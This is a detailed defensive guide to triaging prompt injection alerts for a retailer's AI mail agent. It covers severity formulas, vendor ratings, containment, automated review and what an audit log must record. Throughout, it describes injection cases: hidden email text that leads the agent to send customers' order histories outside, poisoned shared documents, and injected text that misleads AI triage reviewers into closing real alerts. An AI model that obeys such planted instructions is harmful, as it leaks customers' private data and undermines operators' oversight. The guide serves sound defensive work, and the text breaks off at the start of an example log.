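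1. If a record outside the agent's control confirms that private data reached someone unauthorised, page someone whatever the score.
2. If a flagged run executed an irreversible action outside its normal pattern, or its status is still unknown when the run ends, page someone.

Under the first rule, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the extent of the loss. The attacker may have sent the same email to other inboxes, and the retailer may have a legal deadline for notifying the customer. Neither a detector's flag nor the agent's own statement that it sent the data counts as confirmation.

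The second rule has to be narrow. Nearly every run at the retailer ends with an email to a customer that cannot be recalled, and the detector flags 11,000 runs a day. A rule that paged someone for every irreversible action in a flagged run would page thousands of times a day. If it covers only mail to new outside addresses, the earlier assumptions imply about 51 pages a day, still more than two an hour. This override is practical only after the retailer has limited the addresses to which the agent may send order details. After that, a page would mean that the limit had failed or that the agent had bypassed it.

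A real weakness of the formula is that expected loss doesn't distinguish between harm that has already happened and harm the retailer can still prevent. The email's data has already gone, but all the harm from the shared document is still preventable, so one could argue that the document should come first. The retailer can deal with this by having software hide a flagged document from all agents until someone has reviewed it, which takes seconds and is easy to undo. The document's ticket can then safely wait, even over a weekend, but an analyst still has to deal with the email.

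The software should recalculate an alert's priority whenever the evidence changes. GitLab sets severity during initial triage and doesn't allow changes afterwards. That keeps deadlines and staffing stable once people have started work, but it suits injection alerts badly because their status may change from unknown to executed a minute after the first score. Microsoft Defender's ranking system, which Freitas and colleagues describe, rescores an incident each time a new alert joins it, with a median delay of five seconds.

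### Severity after an incident is confirmed

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) has a different method, for incidents that a team has already declared. Responders give a score from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) for each of five kinds of impact:

- the function and performance of the AI system
- the integrity and confidentiality of data and intellectual property
- the availability of operations
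- reputation and finances
- the effort needed to put things right

The highest of the five scores becomes the severity of the incident. For example, if the retailer's leaked order history scored 3 for data, 2 for function, a single score of 2 for reputation and finances, and 1 for each of the other two, its severity would be 3. Averaging the scores would give 1.8, which would understate the data loss. In the guide's example response target, a team has less than 15 minutes to start containing a critical incident, less than four hours to remove the cause and less than eight hours to restore the service.

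OWASP's method does not account for probability. That is reasonable after a team has confirmed an incident but would work badly on a queue of unconfirmed alerts. The newsletter and the malicious email reached the same agent, which could leak the same data in either case, so a team scoring potential impact would rank them equally. The retailer should use the product formula until it has confirmed harm, then OWASP's method.

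Taking the highest score also ignores how many of the scores are high. An incident that scores 4 for data and 1 for everything else gets the same severity as one that scores 4 on all five. A team with two critical incidents at once will need another way to decide which to handle first, such as the number of people affected.

### A fixed label for each type of alert

Many products avoid these calculations by giving every alert of a given type the same severity. Microsoft's list of alerts for AI services, in the version from February 2026, includes these ratings:

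| Alert | Severity |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempt that the filter blocked | Medium |
| Jailbreak attempt that the filter detected but did not block | Medium |
| Injection hidden in invisible characters | High |
| Credentials found in a model's response | Medium |
| Anomalous tool invocation | Low |

It seems odd to rate blocked and unblocked jailbreaks the same. The rating is partly defensible because Microsoft says the filter may let an attempt through when confidence in the detection is low, so an unblocked attempt may have a lower $p$ as well as a higher $q$. But an attempt may also get through because the operator set the filter only to detect. In that case, $p$ is no lower and the attempt is clearly more serious. The rating also conflicts with Microsoft's general definitions, which use Low for possible false alarms and blocked attacks.

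The High rating for invisible characters is easier to defend, since ordinary writers have few reasons to hide instructions that way. But anas_hadidi rated the same alert Medium in December 2025, so a team that bases response times on these labels should record which version it used.

Microsoft rates an anomalous tool invocation Low, presumably because unusual calls are often harmless. That rating would probably be wrong for the retailer. Under the earlier assumptions, about 50 malicious runs and 100 harmless ones try to write to a new address each day, so an attempt has a 33% chance of coming from an injection, even without a flag from another detector. An ordinary flag on incoming text has a 0.7% chance. The comparison is rough because Microsoft's alert covers many kinds of unusual call, but it shows how much the right order of priority depends on the agent.

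Fixed labels have practical advantages. A team can use them immediately, before anyone has listed each agent's tools or measured its false alarms. Two analysts will give the same alert the same rating, and a manager can write one procedure for each type. The team can also easily compare this month's number of High alerts with last month's, provided nobody has changed the labels.

The main drawback of a vendor's default ratings is that the vendor can't know the operator's circumstances. Sublime Security gives the example of an email that tries to steal a Microsoft 365 password, which is less serious if an organisation's staff log in with hardware keys. Sublime sets its default ratings for organisations with minimal protection of this kind. Microsoft's jailbreak label is the same for an assistant without tools as for an agent that can issue refunds.

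Freitas and colleagues measured how well severity labels rank ordinary security incidents. Security experts reviewed the full incident queues of 1,000 Microsoft customers and chose the incidents that most needed attention, without seeing any system's ranking. They considered urgency, business impact, signs of ongoing compromise, the number of systems affected, sensitive assets and whether someone had already contained the problem. Freitas and colleagues then counted how many of each method's top ten incidents were also in the experts' top ten.

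| Method | Share of the top ten that matched the experts' |
|---|---|
| Random order | 9.5% |
| Time order | 13.7% |
| Number of alerts in the incident | 46.7% |
| Highest severity label | 52.1% |
| Rare signals, without expert adjustments | 78.6% |
| Microsoft's full system | 92.8% |

Ordering incidents by severity worked far better than ordering them by time, but it still missed about half of the incidents that the experts would have opened first. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites earlier reviews that also describe severity alone as inadequate.

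Microsoft's system treats the label as one signal among many. It splits an incident into components, such as the detection rule, the attack technique and any critical machine involved. Components that are rare across Microsoft's customers add more to the incident's score, and repeats of the same component add less each time. Researchers can multiply a component's weight by a factor of 0.1 to 2. They mostly use this to reduce the weight of noisy components, because a rare component isn't necessarily urgent.

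The 92.8% accuracy may be somewhat overstated. Microsoft's security researchers helped set the weights, and security researchers also chose the incidents that counted as correct, so some of the agreement could come from shared opinions. The test also compared rankings with expert judgement, not with the harm that followed. It used general security queues, and injection alerts usually have less history, so the retailer shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

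A newer Microsoft product, which protects agents on local machines, varies the label. Microsoft says that if the operator has turned on blocking, an injection alert can range from Low to Critical depending on the assessed risk. In audit mode, where Defender records injections without stopping them, every alert is Informational. This makes sense while a team is testing the detector, but an injection that the agent was free to follow gets a lower label than the same injection would if Defender had blocked it. During the trial, a team should check the action status of these alerts and not rely on the label.

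### How to rank a blocked attempt

A good argument for ranking blocked attempts low is that the control worked, no data left and analysts have limited time. In AWS's *Severity levels of GuardDuty findings*, low severity covers suspicious activity that did not compromise the customer's systems, such as a port scan or a failed intrusion, and AWS recommends no immediate action. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request* (2024) is also low severity, although several violations in one request suggest that the user is violating the policies on purpose.

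The opposing view is that a blocked attacker can try again. The security company ARMO advises teams to confirm that an attack was stopped and then make sure the attacker cannot repeat it. ARMO treats whether an attack was blocked as separate from its severity, since a blocked attempt and an active compromise can have the same severity but need very different responses.

If a filter catches 81% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends five variants of an attack has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. The model may still ignore that variant, but in Anthropic's tests, repeated attempts often succeeded against many models.

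Some rules already treat repeated violations as more serious. Elastic raises the severity from low to medium when one user violates guardrails repeatedly during a session. OWASP recommends paging the SOC after a sudden burst of blocked outputs. One of its example rules suspends an access key and notifies the person on call after more than 50 failed content checks from one IP address within ten minutes.

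The two sides are partly answering different questions. The blocked action caused no loss, so its priority should be close to zero. The same source could still succeed later, and the retailer needs a second calculation for that risk. For the jailbreak against the assistant without tools, the result is again close to zero, because even a successful variant would do little damage. For the shared document, the future risk accounts for the whole score of 31.

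The priority also depends on where the attack was blocked. A refused tool call is less serious than an executed one, but it often indicates a greater risk to other agents than a blocked input does. The filter in the example stopped the document before the agent read it, so nobody knows whether the model would have obeyed. If the agent had instead read the document and a policy had refused its attempt to mail a file to a stranger, we would know that the model obeyed. If that evidence raised the estimated chance for each of the other 40 agents from 2% to 20%, $q$ would be almost 1 and the priority would rise from 31 to 57, enough to page someone.

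Follow-up is least useful for ordinary blocked emails, because an analyst can block the sender but the attacker can open another account within minutes. The retailer should therefore leave single blocked emails in the lowest priority band, raise the priority if attempts from the same source continue, and always follow up malicious text in a place that other agents can read. Removing that text removes most of the remaining risk, unless an agent has already copied the instruction to its memory.

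### Numbers or simple tiers

A numerical priority such as 38 is less precise than it looks. Splunk's detections come with numerical scores, but Splunk says in *How are risk score calculated for RBA* that the impact and confidence values are "somewhat arbitrary" and depend on the detection's author.

If the chance that each agent obeys the shared document could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%, and the loss anywhere from 30 to 100, the alert's priority could be anywhere from about 5 to 92. That range covers everything from a review the next working day to an immediate page. The email's range is similarly wide, so the difference between 38 and 31 is almost no evidence of which alert is more urgent. The gap between these two alerts and the other two is large enough that such errors wouldn't change their order. Even if the jailbreak's $q$ and $L$ were both three times higher, its priority would still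 be below 1.

Analysts can agree quickly on simple tiers, such as urgent, soon and later, without arguing over small differences in score. But tiers alone don't rank the alerts within each tier. If "low probability" means anything under 10%, a flagged email with a 0.7% chance of being a real attack gets the same rating as one with a 7% chance, even though the second has ten times the expected loss if everything else is equal. With 11,000 alerts a day and time to review about 160, the retailer needs to know which low-probability alerts to open first. Three levels for each of the three inputs would also produce 27 combinations, and someone would have to assign each one to a tier by hand.

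Another option is to apply the inputs in sequence. Google Threat Intelligence's *DTM Alert Severity Definitions and Examples* describes a system that first uses confidence to remove obvious noise, then rates the remaining alerts by potential impact. This is simple and saves work, but it can discard an unlikely alert before anyone considers what the agent could do. At the retailer, even a 1% confidence threshold would remove the average flag on incoming text, along with many flags on real attacks.

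The retailer should use rough numbers to calculate the priority and show analysts a tier. For $p$ and $q$, it can choose from a few values, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, because it rarely has evidence for more precise ones. The software can sort alerts within each tier by the calculated number. Next to the tier, it should show the inputs and the evidence for each, such as "agent wrote to a new address; mail service confirms delivery". In a survey by Freitas and colleagues, all 17 customers said that seeing the main factors helped them understand a score, but only ten said without reservation that the scores reflected real priority. The sample was small and the customers had chosen to respond.

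The priority calculation should use the uncapped loss, not the loss scale's maximum of 100 points. Suppose an injection has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the whole customer database, which would cost £1 million. The expected loss is £1,000, or 10 points, which is enough for a ticket. If the software caps the loss at 100 points (£10,000) before multiplying by the probability, the priority falls to 0.1 and nobody looks at the alert. Microsoft avoids a similar problem by showing customers a score of at most 100 but ranking incidents by the uncapped score.

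The retailer can improve its estimates by saving the inputs for each alert and comparing them with what the review finds. If only three in ten alerts with a $p$ of 0.8 contain a real injection, it should lower that estimate. The retailer should also check a sample of alerts from the lowest band, because otherwise it would never learn that it had scored a type of attack too low.

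## Carrying out the first review of an alert

An analyst who opens the top alert in the retailer's queue has about five minutes to close, hold or escalate it. Escalating it means passing it to the people who will investigate it fully or fix the cause. Holding it means leaving it open, with any containment in place, until someone supplies a missing fact.

### Six questions

The questions follow the order of the run, from the arrival of the text to its effects elsewhere.

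| Question | Supports closing | Holds | Escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where did the text come from? | A known source that no other run reads | The record does not identify the source | A page, document or memory entry that other runs can read |
| 2. Did the model read it? | No, a filter removed it first | The log lacks the model's input | Reading alone does not escalate |
| 3. What did the agent do next? | Only its normal actions | The run is unfinished, or its record stops early | It saved the instruction to memory |
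| 4. Did the user ask for that? | Yes, in words outside the flagged text | The request is ambiguous | No |
| 5. Did the action take effect? | No | The status is unknown | Yes, and nobody had asked for it |
| 6. Who else met the same content? | Nobody, or only runs that ignored it | The search failed or was incomplete | Another run acted on it |

The analyst should escalate an alert if the answer to any question calls for it, and the alert's priority determines how quickly. If no answer calls for escalation, the analyst can close the alert only when the answer to every applicable question supports closing it, and should otherwise put it on hold. If a filter removed the text before the model read it, the analyst can skip questions 3 to 5 but should still ask question 6, because another agent may have no filter. If the model attempted an action that nobody requested, the analyst should escalate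 the alert even if a control blocked the action, because the attempt suggests that the model obeyed the injected instructions.

A held alert needs an owner, a deadline and a note of the missing fact, or it joins a second queue that nobody reads. Even so, holding an alert is better than guessing the verdict. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), which tests language models as investigators, argues that eliminating wrong verdicts is worth more than reducing the number of uncertain ones, and the same reasoning applies to a human reviewer with only five minutes.

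None of the questions is about how alarming the text looks. Zenity's *AI Incident Response*, a vendor's playbook, similarly advises teams to base severity on actual impact and continuing access.

The account name on a tool call does little to answer question 1. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* notes that when an AI application calls another service, the address and client fields in the log identify the application. Every message from the retailer's agent carries the account name "mail-agent", so the analyst has to trace the run back to the email that started it.

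To answer question 2, the analyst needs the model's actual input. A document can turn up in a search without reaching the model, because software often shortens long documents or sends the model only a few passages. AWS warns that its Bedrock service does not record prompts and responses by default, and that an investigator without those records cannot determine what the model received or produced. If the records are missing and the agent then did something unusual, the analyst should assume that the model read the text.

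Question 4 is the hardest. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini assistant in which a calendar invitation contains hostile instructions, and the assistant reads them while answering a harmless question. If the assistant then sent an email, the analyst could compare the email with the question and see that the user never asked for one. The agent's reasoning is weak evidence, since a hijacked model may describe the attacker's instruction as the user's wish. At the retailer, the user is the customer, so the analyst should check whether the request appears in the visible part of the customer's message and whether the retailer lets customers make it.

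For question 5, the analyst should look at the mail or payment service's records instead of the agent's reply. For question 6, an empty search result supports closing the alert only if the search works. The analyst can test this by checking whether the search finds the flagged email. If it doesn't, the analyst has probably chosen the wrong dates or searched for text that the software stores in another form.

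AWS suggests asking much the same questions: what went into the model, what it produced, what private data it could reach and whether anyone made unauthorised changes. But its worked example begins with stolen cloud credentials, so it has little advice on containing an agent that has followed a planted instruction.

### The retailer's email

The flagged text is a hidden passage in the body of message 8842. The message came from an address that matches no customer, and the passage isn't quoted from anyone else. Entry 1 of the log for run 77120 contains the passage, so the model read it. Nine seconds after the flag, the agent searched the orders and issued a request to send a customer's order history to an outside address.

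Suppose the visible part of the email asks only when a parcel will arrive. Nobody legitimate asked for the order history, so the analyst can escalate at this point. The mail service's record then confirms that it delivered the message, so the retailer has lost private data and should page someone.

The analyst searches for the hidden passage and finds it in the flagged email and six others from that week. The agent ignored the instruction and answered normally in five of those six runs. In the sixth, which involved an email the detector had missed, it sent out another customer's orders. Without question 6, the retailer would not have known to inform this second customer.

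### First containment steps

The analyst can often limit the damage before anyone fully understands what happened. Each step has drawbacks, and at the retailer some are much more serious than others.

| Step | What it prevents | What it costs the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | Further actions in this run | One customer waits |
| Quarantine the email or document | Other runs reading the same text | Very little for an email; for a help page on returns, the agent can't answer questions about returns |
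| Hold outbound messages to new addresses | More data leaving by this route | About four legitimate messages delayed for each hour of the hold |
| Freeze the agent's memory | New runs storing or retrieving a planted instruction | Returning customers have to repeat themselves |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Everything the agent does through that account | About 4,200 runs stop each hour |

These figures assume, as before, 100,000 runs a day, about 100 of which harmlessly write to a new address. Holding every outbound message would be almost as disruptive as revoking the credentials, because nearly every run ends with a reply.

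For this email, the analyst should hold mail to new addresses and quarantine all seven messages. Pausing the run won't help because it finished in under a minute; pausing is more useful for an agent that works for hours. The analyst should also check whether any of the seven runs wrote to memory. If one did, or if this is unknown, the analyst should freeze both writes to memory and retrieval from it, because an instruction already stored there could still influence later runs.

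Revoking the credentials makes sense if the agent is still causing harm and the narrower steps haven't stopped it. Here, revocation would affect every run because they all share one account. If the retailer issued a separate, short-lived credential for each run, an analyst could cut off just one. Revocation may also take time to work, since some services accept an existing login token until it expires.

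Analysts should be free to take steps that are reversible and cause little disruption without seeking approval. Software can take some of these steps too, and Canale measured the trade-off in a simulated company network. When software acted on a language model's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes and left people six reviews a day. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, but took a median of 28.7 minutes and had 76 reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless activity. The retailer would barely notice if those two actions quarantined emails, but it would have two needless outages a day if they revoked the agent's credentials.

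### Preserve the evidence before deleting anything

Deleting a suspicious email, though a natural reaction, removes the exact text the analyst needs to search for other copies and the headers that may help trace the sender. If the analyst is wrong about the email, deleting it also loses a customer's genuine complaint. Deleting a poisoned memory entry can remove the record of which run wrote it and which runs retrieved it.

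Before deleting anything, the analyst should save the original message with its headers, the record of the run, any memory entries it wrote and the version of any document it read. The analyst should also record a hash of each file, when it was copied and who copied it, to help show later that nobody changed it. If the run is still going, the analyst should pause it rather than shut it down, because a shutdown may erase working data that the software hasn't yet logged.

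The analyst can quarantine the text first and copy it as evidence afterwards, because quarantine removes the agents' access to the text but keeps it intact. Deletion can wait until after the full investigation.

### How well automated review works

The retailer gets 11,000 alerts a day, too many for people to ask six questions about each one at five minutes an alert, so an automated first review is tempting. Tests of automated review on prompt injection alerts are hard to find, and the best measurements come from general security alerts, such as those for suspicious logins and web requests.

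Turcotte and colleagues ran AACT, a conventional classifier, live at Sophos for six months. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduced ALERT-BENCH, a test in which a language model receives an alert and has to search a working SIEM for evidence. The paper compared five common ways of organising the model's work with its own system, AIDA. Canale had two Gemini models review alerts that software had assembled from several weak signals. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models on alerts from a laboratory network, given one at a time with a minimal prompt.

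| Automated reviewer | Test | Real attacks lost | Removed from the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACT | About 3.1 million live alerts | 1.36% | 61% of alerts |
| Five common approaches | 1,247 replayed alerts | 40.4% to 70.2% | 86% to 91.5% of alerts |
| AIDA | The same 1,247 alerts | 3.1% | 81.6% of alerts |
| Two Gemini models, no fixed policy | 114 alerts from a simulated network | 31% to 44% | About 90% of false alarms |
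| Eight general-purpose models | 178 laboratory alerts | 4% to 44% | 9% to 89% of false alarms |

The rows measure slightly different things. For example, the AACT figure counts wrongly closed alerts, while the Gemini figure counts attacks that earlier stages detected but that produced no alert. Even so, the range is wide, and a language model with access to the right records can still dismiss a large share of real attacks.

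Tsegai and colleagues traced many of these errors to empty searches. ReAct, an approach that chooses each search based on the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The models often treated an empty result as a reason to dismiss the alert, although it showed only that one search had found nothing. Asking a model to check its own work made the results worse. In one approach, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

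AIDA sets a higher standard for closing an alert than for escalating it. It escalates an alert only if there are concrete signs of an attack, and closes one only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the search has been sufficiently complete. On average, it made 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Three models share the review. The first gathers evidence and gives a verdict. The second receives the evidence, but not the first model's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. The third then decides or requests more evidence.

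Most of the gain may come from these rules rather than the extra models. On a subset of 300 alerts, AIDA's first model alone had an F1 score of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first model alone also used less than a fifth as much text.

If AIDA's error rates held at the retailer, it would pass on about 78 of the 81 real injections and 129 of the 10,989 false alarms. Analysts would have 207 alerts a day, 38% of them real, and the model would cost about $1,200 a day. These estimates are probably too optimistic. Of the 225 attack alerts in the test, 220 came from two kinds of website scanning, and many of the harmless alerts were successful logins, which are much easier to tell from an attack than a customer's email full of instructions.

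The evidence for AACT is the strongest because it comes from real use. AACT predicts how likely an analyst is to investigate an alert, based largely on how often analysts have recently investigated similar ones, and closes the alert if that likelihood is below a threshold. In all but two cases, the attack behind a wrongly closed alert also set off another alert that AACT handled correctly. But the method needs a history of good decisions. For the retailer's detector, that history would consist almost entirely of false alarms, so a similar system might learn to close everything the detector flags. It would need features such as the recipient's address and the action status to find the few real attacks.

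Canale shows that a fixed policy can limit the damage from a model's mistakes. Under the policy, alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts, and the model may close the others only if it reports at least 90% confidence that they are harmless. In three simulated worlds, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided, and the model missed none of the other 25. False alarms still fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new worlds, the model missed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision.

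The confidence rule was the weaker part of this policy, because some smaller models that Canale trained reported 90% confidence in every answer. The retailer should base its policy on recorded facts instead. For example, the software could keep an alert open if the agent wrote to a new address, issued an unusually large refund or left an action with an unknown status.

Automated reviewers seem to be worse at prioritising alerts than at separating real alerts from false ones. The highest F1 for separating real from false alerts was 85.84% among the eight language models that Rieger and colleagues tested. The highest F1 for assigning one of four priority levels, averaged over the levels, was 32.39%. No model got more than half of the priorities right, although labelling every alert "low" would have been right 76% of the time.

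This doesn't prove that the models judged urgency badly, because the study treated the detection tools' own severity levels as the correct answers and showed the models each alert without its context. There were also only five critical alerts, and most of the models were already old by 2026. In contrast, *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.2% accuracy in grading risk with models trained specifically on labelled security alerts. The retailer won't have enough labelled injections for that, so it should calculate the priority with ordinary software and use a model, at most, to help answer the six questions.

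Classification also depends on context. Elastic found that AI agents reviewing alerts in its own SOC were right only about 60% of the time when they looked at only the current alert and investigation records. Training can also matter more than general ability. A simple classifier that Rieger and colleagues trained on their laboratory alerts reached an F1 of 89.64%, higher than any of the eight language models, though these had no such training.

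### When the evidence is written to control a model

The evidence in an injection alert includes text that someone wrote to control a language model, which the evidence for a suspicious login usually doesn't. If the retailer gives the alert to an AI reviewer, the reviewer may obey that text too. It could close the alert, write a reassuring summary or, if it has tools, release the quarantined email or send data elsewhere. Canale found in tests that attackers' text can lead a triage model to close real alerts.

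Real attacks are the alerts most likely to mislead the reviewer in this way, because harmless emails rarely contain instructions about what to conclude. The reviewer could miss many attacks and still have a low overall error rate, since attacks make up less than 1% of the retailer's alerts.

The hazard continues after the first review. The injected text may sit in a subject line, a file name or a customer's display name, and any assistant that searches the logs months later could read it. A summary that quotes the instruction copies it into the case notes, where the next model will read it. Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. AIDA keeps its first model's reasoning from the second, but both read the same evidence, so an instruction in the evidence would reach both.

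One defence is to separate the evidence from the reviewing model's instructions. Software can put the flagged text in a marked field, and the prompt can include an instruction to treat that field as untrusted data, as Canale's does. This is worth doing, but Ye and colleagues' experiments with role labels suggest that the marks alone will not reliably keep the two apart.

A stronger form of separation is to withhold the text from the reviewer. Ordinary code can do much of the review from structured records. It can check whether the passage was in the model's input, which tools the agent called, whether the recipient matches the order, what the mail service did and which other runs contain the same hash. A reviewer that receives only these results never sees the attacker's instructions, so it can't follow them. The code should leave out free text written by outsiders, including names and subject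 lines. AACT has a similar advantage because it works from counts and categories and doesn't interpret the text of messages.

Reviewing some alerts requires reading the text, especially to answer question 4. The retailer could give that job to a separate model with no tools and accept only a fixed set of answers. For example, the model could answer only yes, no or unclear when asked whether the visible message requests an order history. An injection could still produce a false answer, but it couldn't pass a new instruction to the next model. The policy should never close an alert based on that answer alone.

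The retailer should also give the reviewer no power to act. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype triage agent whose controls allow only read-only actions and log every decision. The prototype was tested on only six invented alerts, so it illustrates the design but doesn't show that the design works. A read-only reviewer could still leak data by including it in a web address that it opens. The reviewer should therefore have no internet access and see only the records for the case, and separate code should carry out its decisions.

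A reviewer that could escalate alerts but not close them would be safer still, because the original alert would stay in the queue even if the reviewer obeyed an injection. But it would save less work, because people would still have to close the harmless alerts. A reasonable compromise is to let the reviewer close alerts on runs with only normal actions and have people decide the rest.

People then need to check some of the closures. Turcotte and colleagues regularly sent analysts a sample of alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed, including some from every category. They used the sample to measure the 1.36% error rate and to provide new training data. They excluded AACT's own closures from training so that it would not learn to repeat its mistakes.

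As with unflagged runs, a random sample would find few missed attacks. At AIDA's error rates, a sample of 100 from the retailer's roughly 10,900 daily closures would have about a 2% chance of containing one. The retailer should again favour riskier runs in its sample and send its planted test attacks through the reviewing model, including some with text addressed to that model. The people checking should reach their own verdict before they see the model's, or they may just agree with it.

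To protect human reviewers, the review screen should display flagged text as plain text, with invisible characters made visible and links disabled. It should also warn them not to paste the text into an AI assistant, which might follow the injected instructions.

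## Deciding what the audit log must contain

The analyst could answer the six questions about the retailer's email only because the software had recorded the necessary facts during the run. A short detection event leaves out most of these facts, and nobody can recreate a missing record afterwards. The retailer therefore has to decide in advance what its audit log will contain, and the best guide is a list of the questions an investigator is likely to ask.

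### Records for each question

| Investigator's question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the model read? | The assembled input for every model call |
| Where did each passage come from? | The source, sender or author, time and hash of each piece of outside content |
| What did the agent try to do, and did it work? | The arguments, result and status of every tool call |
| Did an earlier run plant the instruction, or could a later run pick it up? | Every memory read and write, with the run that wrote each entry |
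| What did the controls do? | Every decision by a detector or policy, including decisions to allow |
| Did a person agree to the action? | The approval, the approver and the exact action they approved |
| Whom was the agent serving, and what could it do? | The user, agent and service account, with their permissions at the time |
| What had changed since the agent last behaved normally? | The versions of the model, system prompt, tools, detectors and policies |

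The assembled input is the exact text the software sends to the model after joining the system prompt, the email and everything else. The email text in it can differ from the original if the software has cut or reformatted it. The log can list the pieces of the input in order, with a pointer to each stored piece and a hash of the whole, instead of keeping a full copy for every call. An investigator can then rebuild the input and check it against the hash, but only while the store keeps the exact version of each piece.

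When an agent runs for hours and its input gets too long, its software replaces older text with a summary. The audit log must also contain the text from before and after each summary, because otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the model ignored a restriction or the summary left it out. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average.

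A log can record an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a database call logged without its query or the data it returned. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events the log holds. To check the retailer's rule that order details may go only to the address on the order, for example, an investigator needs the recipient and the address that was on the order when the details were sent. If the log has the order number instead of that address, and the customer has since changed the address, the investigator will compare the recipient with the wrong one.

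The log should record approvals in similar detail. Suppose a policy blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a manager approves the second version. Nian and colleagues point out that someone who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent was getting around the policy. The log should record both attempts and tie the approval to the exact recipient and text. It should also count how many times the agent used the approval, because an agent that retries or restarts may carry out one approved action several times.

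Users sometimes approve an agent's actions in ordinary conversation. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, examined 1,980 recorded runs of airline and retail agents. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything, although none of the agents' 26 tools was for approvals. An investigator could easily miss such permission unless the log links the user's "yes, go ahead" to the action.

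The log should record the model version given in the provider's response as well as the one in the retailer's settings. OpenTelemetry has separate attributes for the model requested and the model that responded, which is useful when a provider diverts some requests to an older model, as Anthropic does. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also recommends logging changes to permissions, plugins and keys, as well as where the model's output went, such as into an email template or a database query.

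Standard instrumentation won't record all this unless a developer configures it to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents optional, and by default it excludes prompts and outputs because they are often large and sensitive. With the default settings, the retailer would know that its agent had called the email tool but not whom it had emailed. For production systems, the conventions recommend storing content separately and putting a reference to it in the log.

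### Links between records

An investigator also has to connect these records, so each one needs a parent identifier that links it to the records it came from. For example, a tool call's record links to the model output that requested the call, and that output's record links to the model input that preceded it.

A call identifier links a tool request to its result. Without it, an investigator may not know which of two simultaneous searches returned a given result. It also helps expose forged results. Kekatos and colleagues tested a check that flagged payments to accounts absent from the agent's earlier records. When they planted one line that looked like a genuine account entry, the check accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the 403 runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the check to accept an account number only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had issued.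 The planted line no longer worked in any run, and the check still caught the same attacks with no extra false alarms. The revised check would fail if the attacker could change the data the lookup returns.

A binding table connects the short labels an agent uses, such as "in-3", to stored records. The same label can refer to a bill in one run and a complaint in the next, so each run needs its own table.

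Shah and Kathrotia measured how much it helps to record the links between pieces of content. They built software that writes a record whenever content moves between the model's input, its memory and the outside world, then planted a fault in 120 test runs. The faults included injected instructions with forged sources and approvals that the agent used twice. An automated trace found the step that caused the fault in 16.7% of runs when it had only a log of tool calls, 98.3% when it had the full records, and 48.3% when the links were removed from those records.

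The 98.3% is probably optimistic. Removing the content links lost 60 of the 118 solved runs, removing the approval and server-state records lost 40, and removing the records of rewritten text lost 18. These losses add up to 118, which suggests that each kind of fault depended on one kind of record. The team designed both the faults and the records, and real attacks may not match the records as closely.

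### Why time order does not establish cause

Timestamps put records in order, but they don't establish which records belong to the same run. If the retailer's runs take 20 seconds on average, about 23 are in progress at any moment, all using the account "mail-agent". Suppose the order service records a search at 09:14:16 and the mail service accepts a message at 09:14:20. Without a shared identifier, the search and the message could belong to different runs.

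Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that analysis alone can't determine which delegation, or grant of authority from a user, an action belonged to if no record states it. When an agent holds two delegations, the log would be the same whichever one the action belonged to. Their worked example doesn't quite demonstrate this, because its two supposedly different ways of dividing six actions give the same result, but the general argument is sound.

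Mishra and Sharad also explain that a session number may not be enough, because a retry can start a new session for the same task and an agent that hands over part of the work may create another. If the retailer's mail agent passed refunds to a second agent, the log should record run 77120 as the parent of the second agent's run. They also want the log to distinguish an action that had no delegation from one whose identifier is missing.

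The order of calls can be misleading even within one run. Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs of a banking agent that made the same three calls in the same order: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The recipient's account number was in the transaction history in the legitimate run, but only in an email in the hijacked one. An investigator can distinguish the runs only by tracing the account number to its source.

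Parent links narrow down the possible causes of an action but don't show which of them influenced it. If six passages were in the model's input when it requested an action, any of them could have influenced the request.

### The log of run 77120

The retailer's log could start with a header for facts that apply to the whole run. For run 77120, the header would record the email thread (3051), the message that triggered the run (8842), the agent (customer mail agent, version 14) and its account ("mail-agent"). It would also list the agent's permissions and the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and policies.

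The binding table has three rows. The log stores a hash with each.

| Label | Stored record |
|---|---|
| in-1 | Message 8842, visible text |
| in-2 | Message 8842, hidden text |
| in-3 | Orders returned by call c1 |

The entries themselves are short because the full text is in a separate store.

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Parents | Call | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:06 | Header | | Model input: system prompt, tool list, in-1, in-2 |
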